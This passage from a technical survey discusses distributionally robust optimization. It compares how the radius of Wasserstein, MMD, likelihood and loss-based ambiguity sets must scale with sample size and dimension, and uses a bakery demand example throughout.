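This holds for every sample, and Chaouach and colleagues point out that it holds for any distribution on $n$ points, so reweighting or moving the points would not help. A Wasserstein ball of radius below 0.33 around 10,000 data points in ten dimensions contains the uniform distribution with probability zero. The argument relies on the data filling a $d$-dimensional region, and a smaller radius can be enough when the data lie on a thin surface within the space.

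### When the ball is as wide as the data space

For bounded data, Chaouach and colleagues also give a formula for the radius in which every constant is explicit. The formula gives a radius of about 112 for the unit cube in ten dimensions, with 10,000 data points, 95 per cent confidence and Euclidean distance. The longest diagonal of that cube is 3.2, and the radius would not fall below it until the sample reached about $3\times10^{19}$ points.

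Two distributions on a space of diameter $D$ are at most $D$ apart, so a ball of radius $D$ contains every distribution on the space, and the worst-case loss over that ball is the model's maximum loss.

The training data can stop mattering well before the radius reaches $D$, as with the critical radius of Azizian and colleagues. The radius needed to move the whole sample to the worst point is the average distance from the training points to it. If the bakery bakes 10 loaves and caps demand at 50, the worst demand is 50, and demand on the four recorded days was on average 39 loaves below that. At any radius of 39 or more, the worst-case loss is 40, regardless of the shape of the record.

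In the ten-dimensional cube, the average distance to a corner is about 1.8, so if a model does worst at a corner, its bound stops depending on the data at a radius of about 1.8. Containment requires a radius of at least 0.33, but the formula certifies a radius of 112. There may well be a useful radius between 0.33 and 1.8, but the formula cannot be used to find it. In 100 dimensions the range is narrower, because containment requires a radius of at least 2.25 and a radius of only about 2.9 is enough to move all the data to the centre of the cube.

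This minimum size applies when the set must contain the whole distribution of $d$-dimensional data and we know nothing more about that distribution. Gao and others do not require the set to contain $P_0$, and prove nearly the same bound with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. We can also keep the requirement and look for a smaller set, either by assuming more about $P_0$ or by covering only the features of it that affect the loss.

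### Projections for linear models

A linear model reduces each data point to a single number. In linear regression, for example, the loss depends on the inputs $x$ and the label $y$ only through the residual $y-\theta^\top x$. If two data distributions produce the same distribution of residuals for a given model, the model has the same expected loss under both, however much they differ otherwise.

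This makes it possible to work in one dimension. Suppose the combination of inputs and label is scaled so that its coefficients form a vector of length 1. If every part of a data point can move freely, the distributions in a Wasserstein ball project to exactly the one-dimensional distributions within the same radius of the projected sample. The bound for this model therefore holds if the projection of $P_0$ is within $r$ of the projection of the sample, and in one dimension that distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Because $\theta$ depends on the data, the condition has to hold for all directions at once, which makes the constant depend on the dimension but leaves the exponent unchanged.

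Kuhn and colleagues describe several results of this type. For linear prediction models, projection gives the rate $n^{-1/2}$. For models that use $k$ linear combinations of the data instead of one, with $k$ between 2 and $d$, a $k$-sliced Wasserstein distance gives $n^{-1/k}$. This distance compares two distributions after projecting both to $k$ dimensions, using the projection in which they differ most so that the result covers every model in the class. With 10,000 data points in 100 dimensions and a model that uses three combinations, the rate falls from $n^{-1/100} \approx 0.91$ to $n^{-1/3} \approx 0.05$.

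A ball in the sliced distance contains $P_0$, but it is larger than the Wasserstein ball of the same radius because it includes every distribution whose low-dimensional projections are close to those of the ball's center. The extra distributions do no harm for a linear model, but the guarantee fails if the same small radius is used to train a neural network, because a nonlinear loss can depend on features that no single projection shows.

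### Independent components

Chaouach and colleagues keep the full distribution but assume that each data point splits into statistically independent blocks. As examples, they suggest networks whose nodes receive unrelated disturbances and groups of robots that each face their own disturbances. They build a Wasserstein ball for each block, and their uncertainty set consists of all products of one distribution from each ball. If the balls contain their blocks' distributions with probabilities $1-\eta_1,\dots,1-\eta_m$, this set contains $P_0$ with probability $(1-\eta_1)\cdots(1-\eta_m)$. With ten blocks, 95 per cent confidence overall requires about 99.5 per cent for each block.

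The rate is $n^{-1/d_{\max}}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the dimension of the largest block. For 10,000 data points in 30 dimensions, splitting the dimensions into ten blocks of three improves the rate from $n^{-1/30} \approx 0.74$ to $n^{-1/3} \approx 0.046$. Enclosing the set in a single 1-Wasserstein ball, to compare sizes, multiplies the radius by a factor proportional to the number of blocks. Even if this factor is ten, the result is 0.46, which is still smaller than 0.74, and the advantage grows with more data.

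This can beat a floor that holds for every distribution on $n$ points because the centre of the new set has far more than $n$ points. If demand for bread and demand for cakes are independent, any day's bread demand could have occurred with any day's cake demand, so four days of records give 16 equally plausible pairs. With $m$ blocks the centre has $n^m$ points, and the floor falls accordingly.

Requiring independence between blocks makes the worst-case problem harder to solve. A mixture of two product distributions is usually not a product distribution, so the set is not convex, and the paper's reformulation covers only losses that are sums or products of one term per block. The paper therefore proposes a larger convex set, which limits the transport cost in each block separately but does not require independence. This set shrinks at the same rate and allows many more loss functions.

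Both sets are centred on a distribution whose blocks are independent, so they can also miss the true distribution if the blocks are dependent. For example, demand for bread and demand for cakes are dependent if rain keeps customers away from both. As the sample grows and the budgets fall, both sets shrink towards a distribution in which the two demands are independent, and they eventually exclude the true one.

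### Maximum mean discrepancy balls

MMD balls need neither independence nor light tails. The MMD is the distance between two averages of feature vectors, where the kernel defines the features. Suppose that the kernel gives every point a similarity of 1 with itself, as the Gaussian kernel does. The feature vectors then have length 1, and an average of $n$ independent ones lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its expectation, whatever the dimension of the data. A standard concentration inequality gives the radius

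$$r=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\eta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

which for 10,000 data points and 95 per cent confidence is 0.034.

The MMD ball can be large even at a radius of 0.034, because radii in MMD and Wasserstein distance are not comparable. As in the bakery example, some of the probability can move any distance, and at this radius the share is at least 2.4 per cent. For a smooth loss in the kernel's function space, the worst-case loss exceeds the training average by at most $r$ times the norm of the loss in that space, but there is no such limit for a loss outside the space.

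The kernel can also reintroduce a dependence on dimension. For uniform data on the unit cube in 100 dimensions and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two typical data points are about four units apart, and the kernel value between them is close to zero. The MMD between the 10,000 data points and a uniform distribution on a second cube, arbitrarily far away, is about 0.029. A ball of radius 0.034 that contains $P_0$ therefore also contains a distribution in which all the data have moved to the distant cube. A wider kernel prevents this, so the width has to grow with the dimension, but a wider kernel is also less sensitive to fine differences between distributions.

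### Distances built from the loss

A Wasserstein ball covers many differences between distributions that cannot affect the decision. If the bakery's total cost is a cost for bread plus a cost for cakes, its expected value depends only on the distribution of demand for each product separately. Whether the two demands rise and fall together does not affect the expected cost, but it does contribute to the Wasserstein distance.

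Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the ambiguity set through the loss itself:

$$\mathcal P=\Big\{P:\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,z)]\le\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta,z)]+r\ \text{ for every }\theta,\ \ \mathbb E_P\big[\|z\|^2\big]\le\Omega\Big\}.$$

A distribution belongs to the set if its second moment is at most $\Omega$ and, for every decision, the expected loss under it exceeds the training average by at most $r$. The set doesn't limit how far the loss can fall below that average, since distributions that lower the loss cannot be the worst case. The theory assumes that the loss is piecewise linear in the data, that decisions come from a bounded convex set, and that $\Omega$ is large enough to cover the second moment of $P_0$.

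Containment then follows at a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. The proof starts from an inequality for one fixed decision, which says that the average of its losses is close to the expected loss. It places a fine grid over the decisions, applies the inequality at every grid point, and uses the fact that neighbouring decisions have similar losses. For independent data and losses between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

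$$r=\frac1{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(m\log\big(1+2RL\sqrt n\big)+\log\tfrac1\eta\Big)}+2\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of decision variables, $R$ bounds their size and $L$ bounds how fast the expected loss changes with them.

The exponent no longer depends on the dimension of the data, but the radius now grows with the number of decision variables. With 10,000 data points, 95 per cent confidence and $RL=1$, the radius is 0.07 for ten variables and 0.18 for 100. For a million variables it would be about 16, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Containment was originally attractive because the size of the model class didn't matter. It matters for this set because containing $P_0$ amounts to the standard requirement that no decision's true loss exceed its training average by more than $r$.

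The definition also caps each decision's worst-case loss at its training average plus $r$. If every decision's worst-case loss equals its cap, DRO minimises the training average plus a constant and picks the same decision as ERM. DRO can pick a different decision only if some decision's worst-case loss is below its cap.

In exchange, the approach works for data that the Fournier-Guillin theorem excludes. It needs only an inequality for a single decision, and Fang and colleagues provide one for losses with heavier tails, for contaminated samples and for data with missing outcomes. They also cover sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. The statistical term in the radius then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the dependence. This factor is about 4.4 at $\lambda=0.9$.

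The experiments compared the method with ERM and 2-Wasserstein DRO for a newsvendor who stocks several products and wants to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes. They omitted 1-Wasserstein DRO because, as in the bakery, it leads to the same orders as ERM for losses of this form. With three products, the targeted set had the lowest average test cost under all four demand distributions, and its lead was clearest when demand had heavy tails. With log-normal demand, the methods were close for one product, and the gap widened as the number of products rose to five.

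In a second experiment, an adversary corrupted a fifth of the training data for a linear regression. A median of block averages, which a minority of bad points cannot distort much, replaced plain averages. A Wasserstein method designed for outliers did reasonably well in low dimensions, but the targeted set was clearly better in 50 dimensions.

These gains are real, but they don't test the formula for the radius, because both experiments used a radius chosen on held-out data. The results are evidence that the set's shape is useful, but they don't show that the set contains the true distribution with the guaranteed probability.

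A targeted set also works for only one loss function. Chaouach and colleagues mention control problems in which a system must solve many optimisation problems under the same uncertainty. A set that contains the true distribution works for all of them, so it is still worth trying to build one.

### Separate transport budgets for separate regions

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also aim at the whole distribution. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has a single budget for moving mass, and the worst-case distribution can spend all of it in the one region that matters most to the decision. With many samples from a roughly uniform distribution, such an imbalance is implausible, because sampling error will be spread across the space. The authors divide the space into regions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ in advance and give each its own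 budget. A distribution $P$ belongs to the set if some transport plan $\gamma$ from $\hat P_n$ to $P$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{(\hat z,z)\sim\gamma}\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat z\in A_k\}\,d(\hat z,z)^p\big]\le \varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every region }k.$$

No theorem yet gives the rate at which these budgets may shrink with $n$. They are instead found by simulation, which requires a known family of distributions that includes $P_0$. The procedure draws many distributions from the family and many samples from each, computes the budgets needed for the set to contain the true distribution, and keeps values that reach the desired confidence for every distribution drawn. The radius of an ordinary Wasserstein ball can be chosen in the same way, so the two sets can be compared fairly.

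Their test places two fire stations in a long, narrow city, each responsible for its own district. Incidents follow a mixture of three uniform distributions, and the family allows each weight to differ from one third by up to 0.1. At 70 per cent confidence, the single ball needed a radius of 0.319, and the three regions needed budgets of 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. In 100 trials, each with a sample of 100 incidents, the local budgets led to a lower true expected cost than the ball 93 per cent of the time for one station and 68 per cent for the other.

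The three budgets add up to 0.404, which is more than 0.319, so the new set allows more movement in total but less from any one region. For a station that serves a single district, the per-region limit is the one that matters. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain without a known family of distributions. Calibrating the budgets required knowing everything about the true distribution except three weights, and knowing each of those to within 0.1. Someone with that much knowledge could also estimate the weights directly.

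## Guarantees that hold although the set misses the distribution

The sets in the previous section had to contain $P_0$, and that requirement is what makes their radius so large. A bound on the loss needs less. For a given model $\theta$, the worst-case loss is at least the true loss whenever

$$\text{some } P\in\mathcal P\ \text{ satisfies }\ R_P(\theta)\ge R_{P_0}(\theta).$$

This $P$ can be very different from $P_0$ and can vary from model to model. Another condition is that some member of the set has the same best model as $P_0$, which helps to locate the best model but does not bound its loss. Under either condition, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is often enough, whereas ensuring that the set contains $P_0$ requires a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. From here on, the model is evaluated on fresh data from $P_0$, so the finite sample is the only source of error.

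### One expected loss among 101 outcomes

Suppose demand at the bakery can be any whole number of loaves from 0 to 100, and the bakery has $n$ daily records. A distribution on these 101 outcomes has 100 free probabilities, because they add up to 1. Write $p_k$ for the probability of a demand of $k$ and $\hat p_k$ for its share of the records, and take the likelihood ball

$$\mathcal P=\Big\{P:\ \sum_{k=0}^{100}\hat p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}\le\frac{q}{2n}\Big\}.$$

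The ball contains $P_0$ exactly when $P_0$ passes a G-test with threshold $q$. For large $n$, the test statistic follows a χ²-distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. Its 95 per cent quantile is about 124, so $q$ must be about 124 for the ball to contain $P_0$ with 95 per cent confidence.

Now suppose the bakery only wants a 95 per cent interval for the expected loss of baking 10 loaves. It can take the lowest and the highest expected loss over the ball. The interval covers the true loss if the ball contains any distribution with that expected loss, so what matters is the divergence from the records to the nearest such distribution:

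$$\pi_n=\min_P\Big\{\sum_{k}\hat p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}:\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[|z-10|\big]=R_{P_0}(10)\Big\}.$$

Art Owen, who developed this method in the late 1980s under the name empirical likelihood, proved that for large $n$ the quantity $2n\pi_n$ follows a χ²-distribution with one degree of freedom. Its 95 per cent quantile is 3.84, so $q=3.84$ is enough.

The sampling error has 100 independent directions, and each adds about 1 to the G-test statistic. Only one of them changes the expected loss of baking 10 loaves. Errors in the other 99 leave this loss unchanged, and the smaller ball's radius does not allow for them. At $q=3.84$, the ball contains $P_0$ with probability about $10^{-51}$ under the χ² approximation, yet the interval covers the true loss in 95 per cent of samples.

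With 10,000 records, the large ball has a radius of 0.0062 and the small one 0.00019. The worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus $\sqrt{q}$ standard errors, where a standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt n$. If that standard deviation is 2 loaves, the large ball adds about 0.22 loaves to the average loss and the small one 0.04. The small ball's margin is 1.96 standard errors, the same as in a standard 95% confidence interval.

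Owen's theorem also covers continuous data, provided the loss has a finite variance. The ball then consists of reweightings of the observed points, so it never contains a continuous $P_0$, but one degree of freedom is still enough. Henry Lam applied this reasoning to DRO with likelihood balls in 2019, and John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong extended it to a broad class of φ-divergences. All of these results are limits for large $n$.

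### From one loss to all models

The interval above is for a loss fixed in advance, whereas DRO picks its model after seeing the data. A bound that covers the selected model usually has to cover every model it could have selected. How much larger the ball must be depends on how many different losses there are:

| What the worst-case loss must bound | $q$ for 95 per cent confidence | Margin in standard errors |
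|---|---|---|
| One loss, upper bound only | 2.71 | 1.6 |
| One loss, upper and lower bound | 3.84 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 losses at once, upper bounds only | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Every combination of 10 fixed functions | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| Every possible loss on 101 outcomes | 124 | 11.2 |

For 1,000 losses, letting each bound fail with probability $0.05/1000$ keeps the chance of any failure to at most 5 per cent. The row for 10 functions uses Owen's theorem for several averages at once. If the ball contains a distribution with the true averages of all 10 functions, it covers every loss built from them. This condition takes 10 degrees of freedom. The last row is containment because, by the separating hyperplane argument, a bound for every possible loss requires the set to contain $P_0$.

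Without containment, the guarantee therefore depends on the model class, as the containment theorem's guarantee did not. This is worthwhile for a small class, because the ball can be smaller, but a class rich enough to produce any pattern of losses requires a ball as large as before.

The lowest achievable loss, $\min_\theta R_{P_0}(\theta)$, is an exception. Lam showed that, under regularity conditions, one degree of freedom is enough for an interval around it, even though the minimum runs over all models. Roughly, when the best model is unique, the selected model approaches it as data accumulate, so only that model's loss matters in the limit.

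### The lowest bound for a given error rate

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) starts with the bound and derives the set from it. The data take finitely many values. A predictor is any continuous function that estimates a decision's expected cost from the decision and the observed frequencies, and it disappoints when the true cost exceeds the estimate. The sample average is a poor predictor by this standard because it disappoints about half the time in large samples.

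Suppose we require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to leading order in the exponent, whatever $P_0$ is. Of the many predictors that meet this requirement, the worst-case expected cost over a likelihood ball with fixed radius $r$ gives the lowest estimate for every decision and every possible set of frequencies. This is a strong argument for DRO, since the requirement itself does not involve an uncertainty set.

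The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that a sample of size $n$ from $P$ has frequencies close to $P'$ falls like $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $P'$ from $P$. Suppose another predictor gives a lower estimate than DRO at some frequencies $P'$. Then some distribution $P$ with $D<r$ has an expected loss above that estimate. If $P$ generates the data, frequencies near $P'$ occur with probability of about $e^{-nD}$, and whenever they do, the predictor underestimates the loss. Since $D<r$, the probability of an underestimate falls more slowly than the required $e^{-nr}$.

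Unlike the small ball in the bakery example, this one contains $P_0$ for nearly every large sample. Van Parys and colleagues point out that they do not choose the radius to make the ball a confidence region, but their proof that DRO meets the requirement still bounds the probability of disappointment by the probability that the ball misses $P_0$. Requiring the error rate to fall exponentially is very strict. Because the radius stays fixed, the estimate remains above the true cost however much data arrives, by approximately $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations of the cost when $r$ is small.

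The finite-sample guarantee limits the probability of disappointment to $(n+1)^{K}e^{-rn}$, where $K$ is the number of outcomes. With 101 outcomes and 10,000 records, bringing this bound below 5 per cent requires a radius $r$ of 0.093, which is 15 times the radius for containment under the χ² approximation. The larger radius makes the guarantee hold at every sample size.

The margin also depends on the observed data. If every record shows the same outcome, a ball of radius 0.05 allows the unseen outcomes a total probability of up to 4.9 per cent. The observed outcome's estimated probability is already 1 and can't rise, so it needs no margin.

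Vishal Gupta derived small sets using a Bayesian approach. A prior over distributions and a sample give a posterior, and the usual set is a credible region, which contains $P_0$ with, say, 95 per cent posterior probability. Gupta requires only that, for each loss considered separately, the worst-case loss exceed the true loss with that probability. Van Parys and colleagues report that suitably scaled Pearson and relative-entropy balls are optimal in Gupta's setting as the sample grows. For 101 outcomes and a large sample, the posterior is nearly normal, so the table's calculation applies. Gupta's requirement reduces $q$ from 124 to 2.71, which makes the set almost seven times narrower in every direction.

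A Bayesian also avoids the problem of choosing the model after seeing the data. The posterior treats the data as given, so the selected model is fixed too, and a guarantee that holds for each loss separately covers it. But the probability is only as credible as the prior. Marek Petrik and Reazul Hasan Russel used Bayesian sets of this kind for Markov decision processes, where a policy determines a sequence of decisions and the transition probabilities are uncertain. They too obtained less cautious policies by not requiring the set to be a confidence region.

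### Covering the best model

For Wasserstein balls, Jose Blanchet and several co-authors developed a counterpart of empirical likelihood. They look for the smallest radius at which the ball probably contains some distribution with the same best model as $P_0$. If $\theta^*$ is that model, the radius has to reach

$$\min_P\big\{W_2(P,\hat P_n):\ \theta^*\ \text{minimises}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta,z)]\ \text{over}\ \theta\big\}.$$

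As a function of the model, this minimum is called the Wasserstein profile.

An uncertainty set can miss the true distribution and still contain one with the same best $\theta$, and estimating a mean shows how small a radius this can require. With the loss $\|z-\theta\|^2$, the best $\theta$ under any distribution is its mean. Shifting every sample point by the error in the sample mean gives a distribution with the true mean, and no transport plan achieves this with less movement. The required radius is therefore the length of that error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any fixed dimension.

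For 10,000 uniform data points in the ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.012 contains a distribution whose best model is $\theta^*$ in 95 per cent of samples, if the shifted points may leave the cube slightly. This ball never contains the uniform distribution $P_0$ itself, which would require a radius of at least 0.33. The best models of all distributions in the ball form a 95 per cent confidence region for $\theta^*$.

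A guarantee about the model does not carry over to the loss. Suppose a bakery's demand is either always 10 loaves or 5, 10 or 15 loaves with equal probability. Baking 10 is the best choice in both cases, but the expected loss is 0 in the first and 3.3 loaves in the second. A set that contains the first distribution but misses the second can therefore identify the best decision and still give a bound on the loss that is far too low.

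Gao also objects that the analysis lets $n$ grow while the dimension stays fixed. Robust methods are most attractive when data are scarce relative to the dimension, and a limit theorem is of little use in that setting. Blanchet and co-authors do have a separate result for one high-dimensional problem, the LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

### Three ways to shrink the radius

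In 2023 Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro worked out how DRO behaves in large samples for different rates of shrinking the radius. The critical rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the sampling error of an average shrinks:

- If the radius shrinks faster, the robust penalty becomes negligible next to the sampling error, and DRO has the same limiting behaviour as ERM.
- If it shrinks at exactly this rate, the penalty and the sampling error are of similar size. The penalty then acts as a regulariser and shifts the normal distribution that describes the result.
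- If it shrinks more slowly, the penalty dominates, and the shape of the set largely determines the result.

For a Wasserstein ball, the penalty is approximately the radius times $V(\theta)$, which measures how strongly the loss varies with the data. Suppose $V$ and the standard deviation of the loss are both 1 for a given model. With 10,000 data points, the sampling error is about 0.01. A radius of $1/n$ adds a penalty of 0.0001, a radius of $1/\sqrt n$ adds 0.01, and a radius of $n^{-1/4}$ adds 0.1. A radius of $n^{-1/10}$, the containment rate in ten dimensions, adds 0.4, which is far into the third regime. For a φ-divergence ball, the penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so the critical radius is of order $1/n$, as in the bakery example.

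The regimes also determine how often the bound fails for a fixed model. When the radius shrinks too fast, the true loss exceeds the worst-case loss in about half of all large samples, just as it exceeds the plain average. When the radius shrinks too slowly, the failure rate goes to zero as the sample grows, but the bound is much higher than it needs to be. One can tune the failure rate to 5 per cent only at the critical rate, and the right multiple of $n^{-1/2}$ depends on the ratio between the standard deviation of the loss and $V$. In the example, that multiple is 1.645.

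### Bounds for finite samples

Gao replaces the limit with a bound for a given $n$, starting with a single loss. The assumption is a transportation-information inequality, which for some constant $\tau$ requires

$$W_p(Q,P_0)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)}\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

In other words, a distribution that is hard to tell apart from $P_0$ statistically must also be close to it in Wasserstein distance. For $p=1$ this is equivalent to tails at least as light as those of a Gaussian, which is stricter than the tail condition behind the containment radius. Bounded data always qualify, with $\tau$ equal to twice the squared diameter of the data space. For a loss with Lipschitz norm $L$, it follows that

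$$R_{P_0}(\theta)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least } 1-e^{-t}.$$

The square root serves as the radius. For 10,000 points in the ten-dimensional unit cube and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.077, which is less than a quarter of the smallest radius at which a ball could contain the uniform distribution.

To cover all models, Gao uses the same kind of grid argument as Fang and colleagues, here over the model's parameters. The radius then grows to

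$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\log N)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of grid points at spacing $1/n$. With $m$ parameters in a region of diameter 1, $\log N$ is at most $m\log(1+2n)$. For ten parameters and the same 10,000 data points, the radius comes to 0.45, which is above the containment minimum of 0.33. The better exponent has not yet paid for the grid. With a million data points it has, since the radius falls to 0.054 while the minimum for containment is still 0.21.

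The true loss can exceed this bound by a remainder of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound needs further conditions to hold for the 1-Wasserstein worst-case loss itself rather than for the average loss plus a Lipschitz penalty. In Gao's theorem, the data space must be unbounded and the loss must approach its steepest slope far from the origin. On a bounded cube, the worst-case loss can be lower than the penalised average because the data can move only a limited distance.

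Gao also uses local Rademacher complexity, a less crude measure of a model class than a grid. It measures how well the losses in a class can match random signs, counting only the losses that vary little with the data. For some linear and kernel models, the radius then no longer depends on the dimension.

### Exact bounds and the critical radius

Azizian and colleagues remove the remainder. Their theorem for 2-Wasserstein balls gives a range of radii, from a multiple of $n^{-1/2}$ up to roughly half the critical radius, at which the worst-case loss bounds the true loss of every model with high probability. Beyond the critical radius, as described earlier, some model's worst-case loss is its maximum loss. The theorem requires strong assumptions: the data lie in a bounded convex region, the losses are twice differentiable, no model's loss is flat across the data, and each loss falls away from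 its maximum in a regular manner. These assumptions exclude neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which is not differentiable at zero.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, need only continuous losses and allow almost any transport cost $c$, including costs for data that mix numbers and categories. Their ball contains every distribution that one can reach from the sample at an average transport cost of at most $\rho$. Their critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ has the same meaning as before but is measured in average transport cost. If it is positive, there are constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that

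$$n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\text{crit}}^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\rho>\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

together guarantee, with probability at least $1-\eta$, that the worst-case loss is at least the true loss for every model in the class.

Their proof never asks whether the ball contains $P_0$. It starts from the dual form of the worst-case loss,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(z_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda(z)=\max_{\zeta}\big[\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda\,c(z,\zeta)\big].$$

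Here $\lambda$ is a price per unit of transport. At a given price, each data point moves to wherever the increase in loss, minus the cost of the move, is greatest. The expression now contains an ordinary average over the sample, and averages concentrate at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Le and Malick show that, with high probability, the sample average of $\phi_\lambda$ falls below its expectation under $P_0$ by at most $\lambda\alpha/\sqrt n$, for all models and all relevant prices at once. Substituting this gives

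$$\text{worst case around } \hat P_n \text{ with budget } \rho\ \ \ge\ \ \text{worst case around } P_0 \text{ with budget } \rho-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\ \ \ge\ \ R_{P_0}(\theta).$$

Sampling error uses up $\alpha/\sqrt n$ of the budget, and whatever is left over is a margin.

The step with the averages fails if the dual multiplier can be arbitrarily close to zero. The multiplier is zero once the budget is large enough to move all the data to the worst points, because more transport then can't raise the loss. Le and Malick prove that below a quarter of the critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, the multiplier under $P_0$ stays above a positive constant, the same for all models. They also prove that half of this constant, $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, is a lower bound on the sample's multiplier at slightly smaller budgets. The final theorem has no upper limit on $\rho$, since a larger budget cannot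 lower the worst-case loss. Well above $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, though, the bound is useless for at least one model.

They also limit how far the bound can exceed the true loss. If the cost is the distance itself, no loss has a slope above $L$, and $\rho+\alpha/\sqrt n$ is at most a quarter of the critical radius, then with high probability the worst-case loss is at most the true loss plus $L(\rho+\alpha/\sqrt n)$. Together the two results limit the excess loss of the DRO solution to the same margin, by the argument Zeng and Lam use under containment.

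The choice of cost affects the rate. With squared distance as the cost, a budget of order $n^{-1/2}$ corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/4}$. For data with fewer than four dimensions, this exponent is no better than the one for a 2-Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution. Under stronger assumptions, Azizian and colleagues get a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ for the same cost.

Both teams also study a smoothed version of the problem, which penalises transport plans that differ from a reference plan and is often easier to compute. The guarantee is no longer exact, because the smoothed worst-case loss bounds the true loss only after one subtracts a penalty. In Le and Malick's analysis, the lower bound on the dual multiplier can become exponentially small as the smoothing in the objective decreases.

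### Containment without model complexity

Zeng and Lam make the opposite trade-off. Their bound on the excess loss, given earlier, does not depend on the rest of the model class but still needs the set to contain $P_0$. With a 1-Wasserstein ball, the bound therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$, and they recommend it when the complexity of the model class is a bigger problem than the slow rate.

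An MMD ball seems to avoid both costs, since it can contain $P_0$ at a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the kernel gives each point a similarity of 1 with itself and the best model's loss has norm $M$ in the kernel's function space, the excess loss is at most

$$\frac{2M}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\eta)}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. The difficulty is in $M$. With a Gaussian kernel, the function space excludes every nonzero polynomial on a region with an interior, so even squared error has no finite norm. Zeng and Lam extend the result to smooth losses outside the space by approximating them with functions inside it, but the bound then shrinks only like a power of $\log n$.

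For χ²-balls on finitely many outcomes, a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ has been proved for $n$ of at least $10^6K^2/(p_{\min}^3\eta^2)$, where $K$ is the number of outcomes and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability. With 101 equally likely outcomes and $\eta=0.05$, this requires about $4\times10^{18}$ observations.

Their experiment shows the bound at its best. The loss is $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v)$, where the learner knows $v$ and the noise $z$ is symmetric around zero. With 200 samples, five dimensions and the widest noise, ERM had an excess loss of around 10, while MMD-based DRO with a tuned radius had one below $10^{-20}$. The best model here is $\theta=v$, and its loss is zero at every data point, so $M=0$ and its expected loss is zero under every distribution. ERM instead fits the noise in the sample average. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but few real problems have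 a best model whose loss is the same on all data.

### How large the constants are

The rate $n^{-1/2}$ describes how the radius shrinks, and a user also needs to know where it starts. In Le and Malick's theorem,

$$\alpha=48\Big(B+\frac1{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)\Big(J+\frac2{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)+\frac{2B}{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\eta},$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute loss and $J$ is Dudley's entropy, a measure of the richness of the model class.

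If $B$, $J$ and $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ are 1 and $\eta$ is 0.05, then $\alpha$ is about 293, and a radius of 0.1 requires more than 8.6 million samples. If $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ is also 1, the separate condition on $n$ requires 2.6 million. With 10,000 samples, the smallest radius in the theorem would be 2.9, nearly three times the critical radius. These values do not describe an actual model, and there is no guarantee that one problem could have all its constants equal to 1. The example does show that constants that look small in the formula can together require millions of samples.

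Less convenient constants require many more samples. For a model with $m$ parameters, $J$ grows like $\sqrt m$. If $J = \sqrt m$ and the other constants stay at 1, a radius of 0.1 requires roughly 900,000 samples per parameter when $m$ is large.

Le and Malick can estimate $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ for linear models. For logistic regression with data in a ball of diameter 1 and coefficient vectors of length 1, their estimate guarantees only that $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ is at least 0.034. Using this bound and keeping $B=J=1$ raises $\alpha$ to about 89,000 and the required sample size to about 800 billion. Their estimates are conservative, and they name several ways to tighten the constants, such as using the structure of a particular model or the fact that training reaches only a small part of the class.

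The containment radius for Wasserstein balls requires light tails but assumes nothing about the model class, while the exact bounds require data in a bounded region, continuous losses and a class of limited complexity. Le and Malick suggest truncating data with longer tails and leave open whether the radius can be independent of the data dimension for nonparametric classes. A positive $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ also rules out any class that includes a perfect predictor, whose loss is zero everywhere. Le and Malick consider this restriction realistic because no model fits the true distribution perfectly.

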